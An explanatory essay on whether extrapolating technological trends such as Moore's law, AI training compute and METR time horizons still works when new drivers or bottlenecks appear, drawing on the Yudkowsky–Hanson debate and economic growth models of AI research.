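# Does Extrapolating Technological Trends Still Work When New Causes and Bottlenecks Appear?

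## What trend extrapolation assumes and what can break a trend

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by finding the pattern in its past measurements and extending that pattern into the future. Forecasters have used it for the cost of solar panels and, more recently, for the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), treats it as one of four quantitative methods for forecasting artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people), along with expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power. The review also calls for monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate, because the causes that produced a trend can change after the forecaster has extended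 it.

The best-known case is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and projected 65,000 components by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's short history *1965*, Moore in 1975 credited the prediction's success to advances in photolithography (printing circuit patterns with light), wafer size and process technology, and to what he called "circuit and device cleverness". He then lowered the expected pace to a doubling every two years.

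The machines and chip designs changed over those ten years. Several lines of engineering contributed to the component count, which kept doubling each year as long as their combined effect was a factor of two. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) separated these contributions, plotting the growth in chip area apart from the gain due to finer lines. Extending such a curve therefore assumes that the combined effect will stay about the same, even if the individual contributions change.

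A *driver* is a cause that produces a trend, such as spending, research effort or a larger supply of chips. A *bottleneck* is an input whose scarcity limits the output however much the other inputs grow. For example, a data centre with enough electricity for 10,000 chips can run only 10,000, even if its owner has bought 50,000.

### The shapes of growth

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, as in 100, 200, 400, 800. If a quantity grows by a factor of g each year, its *doubling time* is ln 2 / ln g years. A quantity that quadruples every year therefore doubles every six months, and one that grows by a factor of 1.41 a year doubles about every two years, which was Moore's revised pace. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies a quantity by 1,024, while the revised pace multiplies it by 32.

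Hyperbolic growth is faster than exponential growth because the growth rate rises with the quantity. For example, a quantity that follows the formula 10 / (10 − t), with t in years, starts at 1 and reaches 2 after 5 years, 4 after another 2.5 and 8 after another 1.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the quantity would double infinitely many times within ten years. No real quantity can become infinite, so something has to stop the growth before year 10, but the formula doesn't show what.

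An *S-curve* (also called logistic or sigmoid growth) looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. The usual formula is x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and m is the time at which x reaches half of K. Dropping the 1 from the denominator gives a plain exponential, which is a close approximation early on because the other term is then much larger than 1. The S-curve lies below this exponential by a fraction x/K of the exponential's value. At 1% of the ceiling the shortfall is 1%, which few measurements of technology could detect. The table compares an exponential that doubles every year with two S-curves that start out almost identical to it.

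| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 113 | 126 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 7,662 |

A forecaster in year 5 sees three nearly identical histories, but ten years later the largest outcome is more than thirty times the smallest. This is one reason the research organisation METR does not fit S-curves to its AI data. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that small differences in early data would give "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. METR also reports no evidence that growth is slowing. This is a fair description of the data, but it can't rule out a ceiling, because the early part of an S-curve shows no visible slowing either. Forecasters usually have to identify a ceiling from other evidence, such as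 physics or a project's cost.

A *trend break* is a lasting change in a trend, either a one-time jump in the level or a change in the growth rate. Suppose a quantity has doubled every year for a long time, most recently from 100 to 200, and the next reading is 600 instead of the expected 400. Nobody can tell from that reading alone whether the trend has broken, or in which way. If the level has jumped, doubling resumes from the higher base, so the next two readings are 1,200 and 2,400, and the quantity stays 50% above the old trend. If growth has changed from doubling to tripling, they are 1,800 and 5,400, and the gap widens every year. If the reading after 600 is 800, the quantity is back on the old trend, and the 600 was an odd measurement rather than a break.

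### One trend, several drivers

Combined effects are easiest to see in *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs and results, estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, and attributes most of that growth to increased spending. The compute for a single training run is roughly the number of chips times the speed of each chip times the length of the run.

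Epoch AI estimates that, for the largest models from 2018 on, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of training runs by 1.53 and the speed of the chips by 1.41. Together, these increases multiplied training compute by about 3.65 a year, which means it doubled about every six and a half months.

If training runs stop getting longer while the number and speed of chips keep growing as before, compute grows about 2.4-fold a year (1.69 × 1.41), and its doubling time lengthens to nearly ten months. After four years, compute is up about 32-fold instead of 177-fold. Growth slows even if runs don't get shorter, because run length contributes to growth only while it is increasing.

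Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because hardware and algorithms keep improving and a developer who commits to a very long run misses those gains. On recent trends, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer, developers could compensate by using more chips. To keep training compute growing by a factor of 3.65 a year, they would have to enlarge their clusters by a factor of about 2.6 a year, up from 1.7.

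These figures are approximate. Fitting a trend directly to training compute gives growth of 4.17 times a year, somewhat more than the product of the three factors. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, because it knows the chip count for some models and the run length for others. For models with data on all three factors, the product grew 4.27 times a year, and the difference from the direct estimate was not statistically significant. Epoch AI left out a fourth factor, how fully developers use their chips, because it had estimates for only 22 models and they showed growth of only about 1.1 times a year.

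In a product like this one, growth in any driver raises output, whatever the others are doing. A bottleneck behaves more like a minimum: the scarcest input sets the output, and any surplus of the others goes unused. Both can produce equally smooth curves while all the inputs grow in step, so a forecaster cannot tell from the curve which one applies. If one input then falls behind, growth in a product only slows, as it did above, but under a strict bottleneck it drops to the lagging input's rate, which may be zero.

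### Two measures of what AI systems can do

Training compute is an input, and most people care more about results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure of results, the *time horizon*. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has an AI agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people take. The time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the agent may finish them much faster or work unattended for much longer.

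The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, into one number. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The absolute values mean nothing by themselves, but a change in the slope over time indicates faster or slower progress. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the statistical model behind the index does not use release dates or compute, so it does not assume steady progress over time. That assumption would tend to smooth away breaks in the trend.

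Both measures need care when extrapolated. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A constant doubling time may therefore conceal uneven progress, and a burst of fast doublings may come partly from the similar difficulty of tasks in the 2-to-30-minute range. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the task set it was using in May 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

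### When something new enters

When a new input, a shortage or a new actor affects one of a trend's drivers, the trend may continue, speed up or slow down, or it may continue only if measured differently.

A trend continues when one driver makes up for another. If developers responded to the limit on the length of training runs by buying chips faster, a chart of total compute would show no kink, and only someone who tracked chips and run lengths separately would see the change. A steady trend is therefore weak evidence that its causes haven't changed. It may be good evidence that people work hard to replace whatever runs out, but it doesn't show how long they can keep doing so.

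If AI systems became a useful input to AI research, we would expect AI progress to accelerate. METR spent eleven weeks at the developer Anthropic studying this question. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders must take much of that attribution on trust.

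A slowdown can come from a bottleneck, a driver that stops growing, or a limit that existed from the start. It can also come from a change in what people count. The Computer History Museum notes that when Moore halved his predicted growth rate in 1975, his newer data contained more microprocessors, which packed components less densely than memory chips did. Part of the slowdown in his curve therefore came from the different mix of chips.

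A trend can end on one measure and continue on another, as happens with benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* models the score on each benchmark as an S-curve in the model's ability, measured by ECI. A model with an ECI of 145 should score about 48% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI, and one with an ECI of 155 should score about 88%. Going from 160 to 170 adds only about four percentage points. A plot of ARC-AGI scores would therefore flatten just below 100% even if ability kept rising as steadily as before, because the test has a maximum score.

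Measures of the same technology can also grow at different rates without any of them reaching a ceiling. In a November 2026 comparison listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year when the index took account of memory and the links between chips, and 2.6 times when Epoch AI counted raw computing operations. The right measure depends on what the forecaster wants to know, and it is best to choose it in advance, because afterward one can nearly always find some measure that stayed on the old curve. The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a related complaint about AI forecasts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that the length of research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI, at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. A few months of data from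 one company are not enough to distinguish a lower growth rate from a lower starting level, but they do give a reason to doubt that AI improves as fast on ordinary work as it does on tidy, automatically scored tasks.

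## The argument over measured curves and their causes

A forecaster who knows that one of a trend's causes is about to change can either keep extending the measured curve or work out what produced the curve and how the change will affect it. The argument for extending the curve is that measurements are firmer evidence than any theory about them. Between 2001 and 2013, a few writers on AI debated the two approaches at length, mostly in relation to Moore's law and without any measurements of AI doing research.

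### Moore's law with faster engineers

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2013) recounts a 2001 conversation with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil's graph showed a $1,000 computer reaching the power of one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all at the historical pace of Moore's law. Yudkowsky asked whether that pace still made sense once there were minds with a billion times as much computing power. Kurzweil replied that such minds were what would keep Moore's law going, and seemed to suggest that the engineering would get harder as fast as the engineers got better. Yudkowsky adds that the answer was impromptu and that Kurzweil may have changed his position since.

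His own view was that chips improve because engineers think, run experiments and build better tools. The 18 months are just how long human engineers take, so faster engineers should need less time. To bring this out, he does a deliberately naive calculation. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and suppose the researchers are now programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next 18 months' worth of research takes them 9 months on the calendar, and the one after that takes 4.5. The total is

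18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 18 / (1 − 1/2) = 36 months,

by which time computers would have doubled in speed infinitely often.

One equation can express the same idea. Let t be calendar time and y the research time the researchers have experienced. Computer speed grows exponentially with research time, so in suitable units it equals e^y. Because the researchers run on the computers, their experienced time passes at the computers' speed, which gives y′ = e^y. Rearranging this to e^(−y) dy = dt and integrating gives y = −ln(c − t), where the starting point fixes the constant c. Computer speed is then 1/(c − t), which grows hyperbolically and approaches infinity as t approaches c.

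With one doubling per 18 months of research, the equation reaches infinity after 18 / ln 2 months, or about 26, rather than the 36 months of the stepwise version. The stepwise version takes longer because researchers have to wait for a full doubling before they get faster machines, while in the equation they benefit from each small improvement immediately.

Yudkowsky doesn't believe in the date, and he accepts that growth might not be even roughly hyperbolic before it reached physical limits. He claims only that research should go substantially faster if researchers can use its results to speed up their own thinking, which makes the old Moore's law a lower bound on the new one. He also notes that the researchers may need faster tools and sensors as well as faster minds. For readers who still prefer the measured curve, he offers the extreme case of minds running a million times as fast as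 human ones. They would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds and the time from Socrates' birth to Alan Turing's death in about 21 hours, so it would be strange if they still needed 18 months to design the next computer.

Kurzweil's answer would hold exactly only if each doubling took twice as much research as the one before. Yudkowsky replies that if difficulty rose steeply enough to prevent an acceleration, human engineers, whose brains weren't getting faster, could not have sustained exponential progress. He adds that it would be a remarkable coincidence if difficulty shot up only when AI took over the research.

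This is a good argument against a sudden jump in difficulty, but a weaker one against a steady rise, because research effort was growing the whole time. Yudkowsky himself points out that the chip maker Intel put in exponentially more money and researcher-hours, though these took longer to double than computing power did. If keeping the doublings steady took growing effort, each doubling was probably harder than the last, but less than twice as hard.

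### The Lucas critique

Yudkowsky connects his position with the *Lucas critique*, an argument that the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. It concerned the Phillips curve, an observed pattern in which inflation tended to be low when unemployment was high, and vice versa. A government could take the curve to mean that accepting more inflation would create more jobs.

Suppose employers and workers agree on wages expecting 2% inflation, and prices then rise by 5%. Labour becomes cheap relative to what firms sell, so firms hire more. But if inflation stays at 5%, workers come to expect it and ask for raises to match. Labour is then no longer cheap, and the extra hiring stops. Economists had measured the Phillips curve while the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was trying to restrain inflation. When it aimed for lower unemployment instead, people changed their expectations and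 the curve shifted.

Lucas concluded that to predict the effect of a new policy, economists should model the things that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences, the available technology and the limits on resources. His critique also applies to Moore's law, which has only been measured while human brains were doing the engineering. Replacing the engineers resembles a change of policy, so the old curve may no longer hold.

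A forecaster who accepts the critique still needs a working causal model to predict where the curve will go instead. Yudkowsky describes one such case, the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in December 1942. Each time Enrico Fermi had the control rod drawn out another small step, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Anyone extending that record would have expected the count to level off again. Before the last step, Fermi announced that this time it would keep climbing. It did, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

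Fermi could say this because he knew that each neutron produced 1.0006 new neutrons on average. That figure exceeded 1 only because it included neutrons that emerged after a delay. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands thinking machines as well as Fermi understood uranium. This limits what he can take from the example, because his account of the causes is a plausible sketch and has not been tested as Fermi's model had.

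### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was the main opponent of such sketches. He argued for the *outside view*, forecasting from the record of similar cases and ignoring the details of the case at hand. In Yudkowsky's summary of the psychology experiments that support it, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they plan this year's in detail. The more detail they imagine, the more optimistic and less accurate their predictions become. Planners of large projects tend to make the same mistake, and experienced outsiders predict better.

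In a 2008 blog post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson also argued that people can invent new mechanisms and abstractions far too easily, so they should test them on familiar matters, where data are plentiful, before applying them to the distant future. The "difficulty" of designing chips is such an abstraction, since nobody measures it directly, and assuming a different hidden quantity might lead to a different forecast. In a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson says his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that they rely on untested abstractions. He suggests collecting examples, checking which claims about an abstraction hold for them, and looking for patterns that the abstraction ought to fit.

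The outside view can take into account past changes in the growth rate, not just the current rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models 54 estimates of world output, covering two million years, as a sequence of *growth modes*, periods in which the economy doubles at a steady rate until a faster mode takes over. It also includes the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison. The doubling times below come from Hanson's preferred version of the model, as revised in May 2000.

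| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140-fold |

The world economy was doubling about every 15 years. In this model, that rate is a halfway stage in a slow transition to a growth mode in which output doubles every 6.3 years. If the next speed-up is about as large as the earlier ones, the economy will eventually double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

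The forecast depends heavily on the choice of formula. Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, which matched the data almost as well (an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%) and gives possible doubling times for the next mode from under three weeks to four years. The data are also rough, because for most of the period economic historians have only population estimates, from which they infer output. *Growth mode* is itself an abstraction. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the much faster growth since the Industrial Revolution could reflect a new mode or continuous acceleration.

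Hanson tested his model with a hindcast that used only data up to 1900. The plain sum of exponentials predicted that the economy would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the full arrival of industrial growth at about 2060 instead of 2020, but it got the new mode's doubling time almost exactly right, at 6.4 years. He concluded that the model is less reliable about timing than about growth rates. Because industrial growth was well under way by 1900, the hindcast can't show whether anyone using the method in 1700 could have predicted it.

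Hanson's published forecasts show how hard the timing is to predict. On 5 June 1998 he wrote in *Long-Run Growth Trends* that the economy might move to a faster growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time of between one month and four years. *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, which he published the same month, uses a different model, based on the supply of investment capital, and puts the change about 150 years away. By December 2000 he was writing that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days.

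In a later IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he counts how often the economy doubled in each era: nine times under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry. By that count, the next transition is already overdue. If the current era instead lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of brains did, the transition comes by around 2075. He also writes that a speed-up of 60 to 250 times would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between a week and a month. But 15 years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 it is three months. His range better fits the 6.3-year doubling time from his earlier model.

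Hanson has named some tests of his own. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he says the shift from foraging to farming should have been gradual, starting around 100,000 years ago, with no sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. As support, he cites early stone-tipped spears and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they fit continuous acceleration as well as they fit his model. One reader complained that "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction, because few people alive now could check it.

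Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machine intelligence to speed up growth. Hanson attributed the acceleration to software copies of human brains, which would let an economy add skilled workers as fast as it could build computers. Yudkowsky thought that faster, larger and better-designed minds would matter more, and that leaving them out made Hanson's estimates predictably too low. Responding to a draft, Hanson said that leaving a factor out of a formal model doesn't mean he thinks it negligible, since every model leaves out something important. That is fair, but the model's forecast still omits whatever the factor would have added.

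### Which cases are similar?

An outside view needs a *reference class*, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar. People in this debate chose different ones. Kurzweil used the record of computing, which implied that the trend would continue. Hanson used the farming and industrial revolutions, which implied an economy that doubles within weeks. Someone in an online discussion used past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true, and concluded that nothing would happen. Others have compared self-improving AI to the origin of life.

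Yudkowsky argues that the outside view works for Christmas shopping because this year's shopping is much like last year's. It should work less well when the new case differs from the old cases more than they differ from one another. If everyone finds a different reference class obvious, that is a sign that the gap is too wide. He adds that past growth follows no single law. Exponentially more computing power has given chess programs only linear gains in playing strength, while Intel's exponentially growing investment produced exponentially faster chips. A forecaster can't choose between these two precedents by asking which feels more like AI.

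People who reason from causes choose different causes, and Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. But in his experience, people who disagree about causes can make progress by looking for evidence of each cause, while people with different reference classes tend to repeat their answers. This advantage depends on having evidence about the causes, and in 2013 nobody had much evidence about AI doing research.

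Lacking a good reference class also doesn't justify assuming that nothing will change. In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Holtz asked how anyone can draw a law from just two transitions in human history. Ege Erdil replied that, for similar reasons, nobody can assume that the present growth rate will continue forever. Both points are sound, and together they justify wider error bars than Hanson or Kurzweil gave.

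### Armstrong's counterfactual test

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who doubted both Hanson's and Kurzweil's patterns, proposed a way to examine forecasts that name no causes. *Counterfactual resiliency*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, describes it as a plausibility test.

1. Write down the past data that the model uses and the event that it predicts.
2. Look for a plausible change to history that would alter the data, and hence the prediction, without affecting the event itself.
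3. Look for a plausible change that would alter the event while leaving the data as they are.
4. If either search succeeds, the model's defenders must abandon it, show that the model rules out the imagined history, or show that the change would not have had the supposed effect.

Hanson's model uses the date at which farming began to predict when brain emulations will arrive. With better wild crops and more animals suited to domestication, farming might have started much earlier, which would change the prediction without making brains any easier to copy. The model also leaves out facts that matter. If humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might be easy to preserve and scan, and emulations could have arrived decades ago. With the same economic history, the model's prediction would not change. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns draws on the whole evolution of life,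 so an extra asteroid strike or two would shift its predictions for computers. According to LessWrong, Armstrong judges that both models fail.

Moore's law seems robust to changes in circumstances. It isn't clear that the doublings would have stopped if silicon had been scarce, Intel had gone bankrupt early, or nobody had thought of some major use for computers. The trend has survived several changes in technology and in what people wanted computers for.

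Some readers replied that the verdicts only reflect the number of past observations. Moore's law had about 25 doublings behind it and Hanson's model had four growth modes, and any pattern that has held 25 times will look robust. This objection has considerable merit, although holding up 25 times under varied conditions is also a good reason to trust a trend. The more serious problem is that human engineers produced all 25 doublings, so the record doesn't show what would happen under the change Yudkowsky asked about. His thought experiment is in effect the search in step 3, since it keeps the chip data the same and makes the engineers a million times faster. Moore's law looks much less secure in that world than in a world without Intel.

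The test may also favour trends that nobody understands. Armstrong admits that the causes of Moore's law are unclear, which makes it hard to think of an event that would break the trend. Hanson's model fails the test partly because historians know enough about farming to say what could have delayed it.

### Is the change already in the trend?

Some critics of Yudkowsky pointed out that engineers had been designing chips on computers for decades. Faster computers had already sped up chip design, so Moore's law already included the feedback he predicted, and the curve had not bent upward. Hanson made a more general version of the point in November 2008, at the start of the debate that he and Yudkowsky later published as a book. He wrote that tools help to improve other tools, often in cycles, and that such cycles are an ordinary part of growth.

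Suppose a doubling takes 18 months, in which people think for 12 months and computers calculate for 6. If the computers become twice as fast, the doubling takes 15 months, and however fast they get, it can't take less than 12 while people do the thinking. If computers do the thinking too, becoming twice as fast halves both parts, and the doubling takes 9 months. This removes the 12-month minimum, at least until another slow step, such as building a factory, limits the pace.

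The objection counts against the naive calculation, but it doesn't show that the old pace would continue. If computers were already helping and the doublings still took as long as before, the problems must have been getting harder, which supports a milder version of Kurzweil's answer.

Other defenders of extrapolation accept that causes matter but doubt that forecasters can list them. The drivers people can name usually explain only part of a trend. More general forces, such as the money to be made from a better product, push people to find a new method when the current one runs out. Forecasters who study the current method can see its limits but not what will replace it, so those who reason from named drivers tend to overestimate obstacles. On this view, people who simply extended the curve have often been right even when their reasons were wrong.

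This is a plausible account of a common error, and later sections test it against the record. But it is incomplete as an argument. It implies that progress will be a series of S-curves, with each new method taking over as the last one levels off, but includes no estimate of how long the flat stretches between them will last. Suppose each method improves a technology tenfold over five years and then stalls. Over 20 years, the technology improves 10,000-fold if each successor is ready when the last method stalls, but only 100-fold if each arrives five years late.

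New methods can arrive on schedule if someone funds the work to make that happen. Yudkowsky mentions that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to match what the industry expected of Moore's law, which would have kept the curve smooth even if progress was harder at some times than at others. That works only as long as spending can keep rising. No one manages the world economy's growth this way, and its flat stretches have been irregular. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory* notes that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, but that no one can be sure whether the latest one will.

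### Direction, size and date

Arguments like these can often settle the direction of a change, but not necessarily its size. If an input that was fixed starts to grow, and nothing else gets worse, output should grow faster than before. How much faster depends on the details. Suppose again that the researchers run on the computers they improve, so their speed doubles whenever computer speed doubles, but each doubling needs more research than the last. If it needs d times as much research, it takes d/2 times as much calendar time.

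| Research needed, relative to the previous doubling (d) | First doubling | Second | Third | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Yudkowsky's naive case) | 18 months | 9 months | 4.5 months | 3 years |
| 1.5 | 18 months | 13.5 months | 10.1 months | 5.7 years |
| 1.9 | 18 months | 17.1 months | 16.2 months | 12 years |
| 2 (Kurzweil's answer) | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months | 15 years |
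| 2.2 | 18 months | 19.8 months | 21.8 months | 24 years |

Progress accelerates if d is below 2. Intel's record, as Yudkowsky describes it, suggests that d was below 2, so he was probably right about the direction. But the record is also compatible with 1.9, where ten doublings take 12 years instead of 15 and the change would be hard to notice in the first few years. General reasoning about engineers can't show whether d is 1.9 or 1.2. The table also can't give a date, because it counts years from when AI can do all of the research, and these arguments don't establish when that will be.

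When two causes change at once, even the direction of their combined effect becomes uncertain. If research speeds up just as new chip factories become too expensive to build, the result depends on which effect is larger. Working that out requires measurements and growth equations with more than one input.

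## What formal models say about new inputs and bottlenecks

Economists often model production from several inputs with the *constant-elasticity-of-substitution* (CES) function. For two inputs, K and L, with equal weights, output is

Y = [½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The parameter σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to machines, cost-minimising firms raise the ratio of machines to workers by about σ percent. Economists call the inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. At σ = 0 the function becomes a strict bottleneck, and at σ = 1 it becomes the square root of K × L.

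Suppose K is the computing power an AI developer uses for experiments, and L is the thinking that goes into its research. Suppose also that AI systems raise L 100-fold while K stays at 1.

- At σ = 0.5, output is 1 / (½ + ½ × 1/100), or about 2.
- At σ = 1, it is √100, or 10.
- At σ = 2, it is (½ + ½ × 10)², or about 30.

| Growth in L, with K fixed | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 |
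|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 2-fold | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000-fold | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

If σ is below 1, output has a ceiling, however much thinking the developer adds. With equal weights, that ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the starting output, so at σ = 0.5 output can at most double. If σ is 1 or higher, output has no ceiling.

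A forecaster would therefore like to know σ, but may not be able to estimate it from past data. While the inputs grow in step, σ makes no difference to output, so only periods in which their ratio changed can help. Even then, doubling L alone gives output of between 1.33 and 1.46 in the table, depending on σ, and few measures of research output are accurate enough to distinguish these values. The differences become obvious only after the new input has grown far beyond its historical range.

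Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research anyway. They collected wages, headcounts and computing costs for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. If firms buy much more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, compute and researchers are good substitutes. Using this test, they estimated σ at 2.58.

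They then counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute, because useful experiments may have to grow as models do. The estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow that value, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean a strict bottleneck. The same 27 observations can therefore fit either the left-hand or the right-hand column of the table, depending on whether useful experiments are assumed to grow with models.

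The raw-compute estimate rests on somewhat better data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every firm and year. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. We do not put much weight on either estimate.

### When research gets harder

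The CES function describes how much research effort a set of inputs produces. Forecasting progress also requires knowing how much technology improves for a given effort. In *semi-endogenous growth theory*, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, the answer is

A′ = θ R^λ A^φ.

Here A is the level of technology, A′ is its improvement per year, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

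g = θ R^λ / A^(1−φ).

If φ is below 1, the denominator grows as technology advances, so each further percentage gain takes more research. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find. With φ = 0 and constant effort, for example, technology improves by the same absolute amount every year, so a growth rate that starts at 10% falls to 5% by the time technology has doubled.

For growth to stay steady, the numerator has to grow as fast as the denominator. Writing g_R for the growth rate of research effort, this means λ g_R = (1 − φ) g, or

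g = λ/(1 − φ) × g_R.

When φ is below 1, steady progress therefore requires steadily rising research effort, as Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found for Moore's law. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, values that economists have used for the whole economy, technology grows a third as fast as research effort.

Now suppose AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of computers, and better algorithms let those computers do proportionally more research. R is then proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). The growth rate rises if λ + φ is above 1, stays constant if it equals 1, which gives exponential growth, and falls toward zero if it is below 1. With λ = 1, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−φ) times as much research as the last. This multiplier is d in the earlier table on faster engineers, where progress accelerated if d was below 2.

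But if the research also needs experiments and σ is below 1, fixed computing power becomes a bottleneck that puts a ceiling on R. Once research effort gets close to this ceiling, it is nearly constant, and growth slows as it does with a constant human staff. Whitfill and Wu show that a lasting explosion then requires φ above 1. They consider this fairly implausible, because with φ above 1, progress would have exploded even with a constant number of human researchers. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI* that even without such a bottleneck, frictions in natural systems typically bend hyperbolic growth into an S-curve long before it reaches infinity. Nobody knows at what point that would happen in AI research.

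The economy may already have gone through a change of this kind in reverse. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson describes two incompatible trends. A simple curve fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE reaches infinity by 2047, while income per person in the richest economies has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year for 150 years. In one model that can explain both, more ideas led to more output for most of history, which fed more people, who had more ideas. Around 1880, families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, which broke this loop, and growth stopped accelerating.

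Davidson gives semi-endogenous models about a 75% chance of explaining the recent steady growth. Most rival models produce steady exponential growth only if some parameter has exactly the right value, such as φ = 1, and economists rarely have a reason to expect that value. Semi-endogenous models instead attribute steady growth to a growing population of researchers. The United Nations expects population growth to slow sharply this century, so these models predict that economic growth will slow toward stagnation, unless AI systems take the place of the missing people, in which case they predict explosive growth.

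### Are the loops in AI research strong enough?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the research equation to AI. In this version, A is *algorithmic efficiency*, which rises when developers need less training compute to reach a given level of performance. The paper examines whether AI could produce a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. Fully automating research wouldn't guarantee this, because ideas may get harder to find faster than automated researchers improve.

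Cunningham and colleagues' basic model has two feedback loops. Existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find, and φ measures this effect. Better algorithms also make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help find better algorithms. They call this the core loop.

They measure each link by its *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the *total elasticity* is the sum over the loops:

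total elasticity = φ + (effect of efficiency on capability) × (effect of capability on algorithmic improvement).

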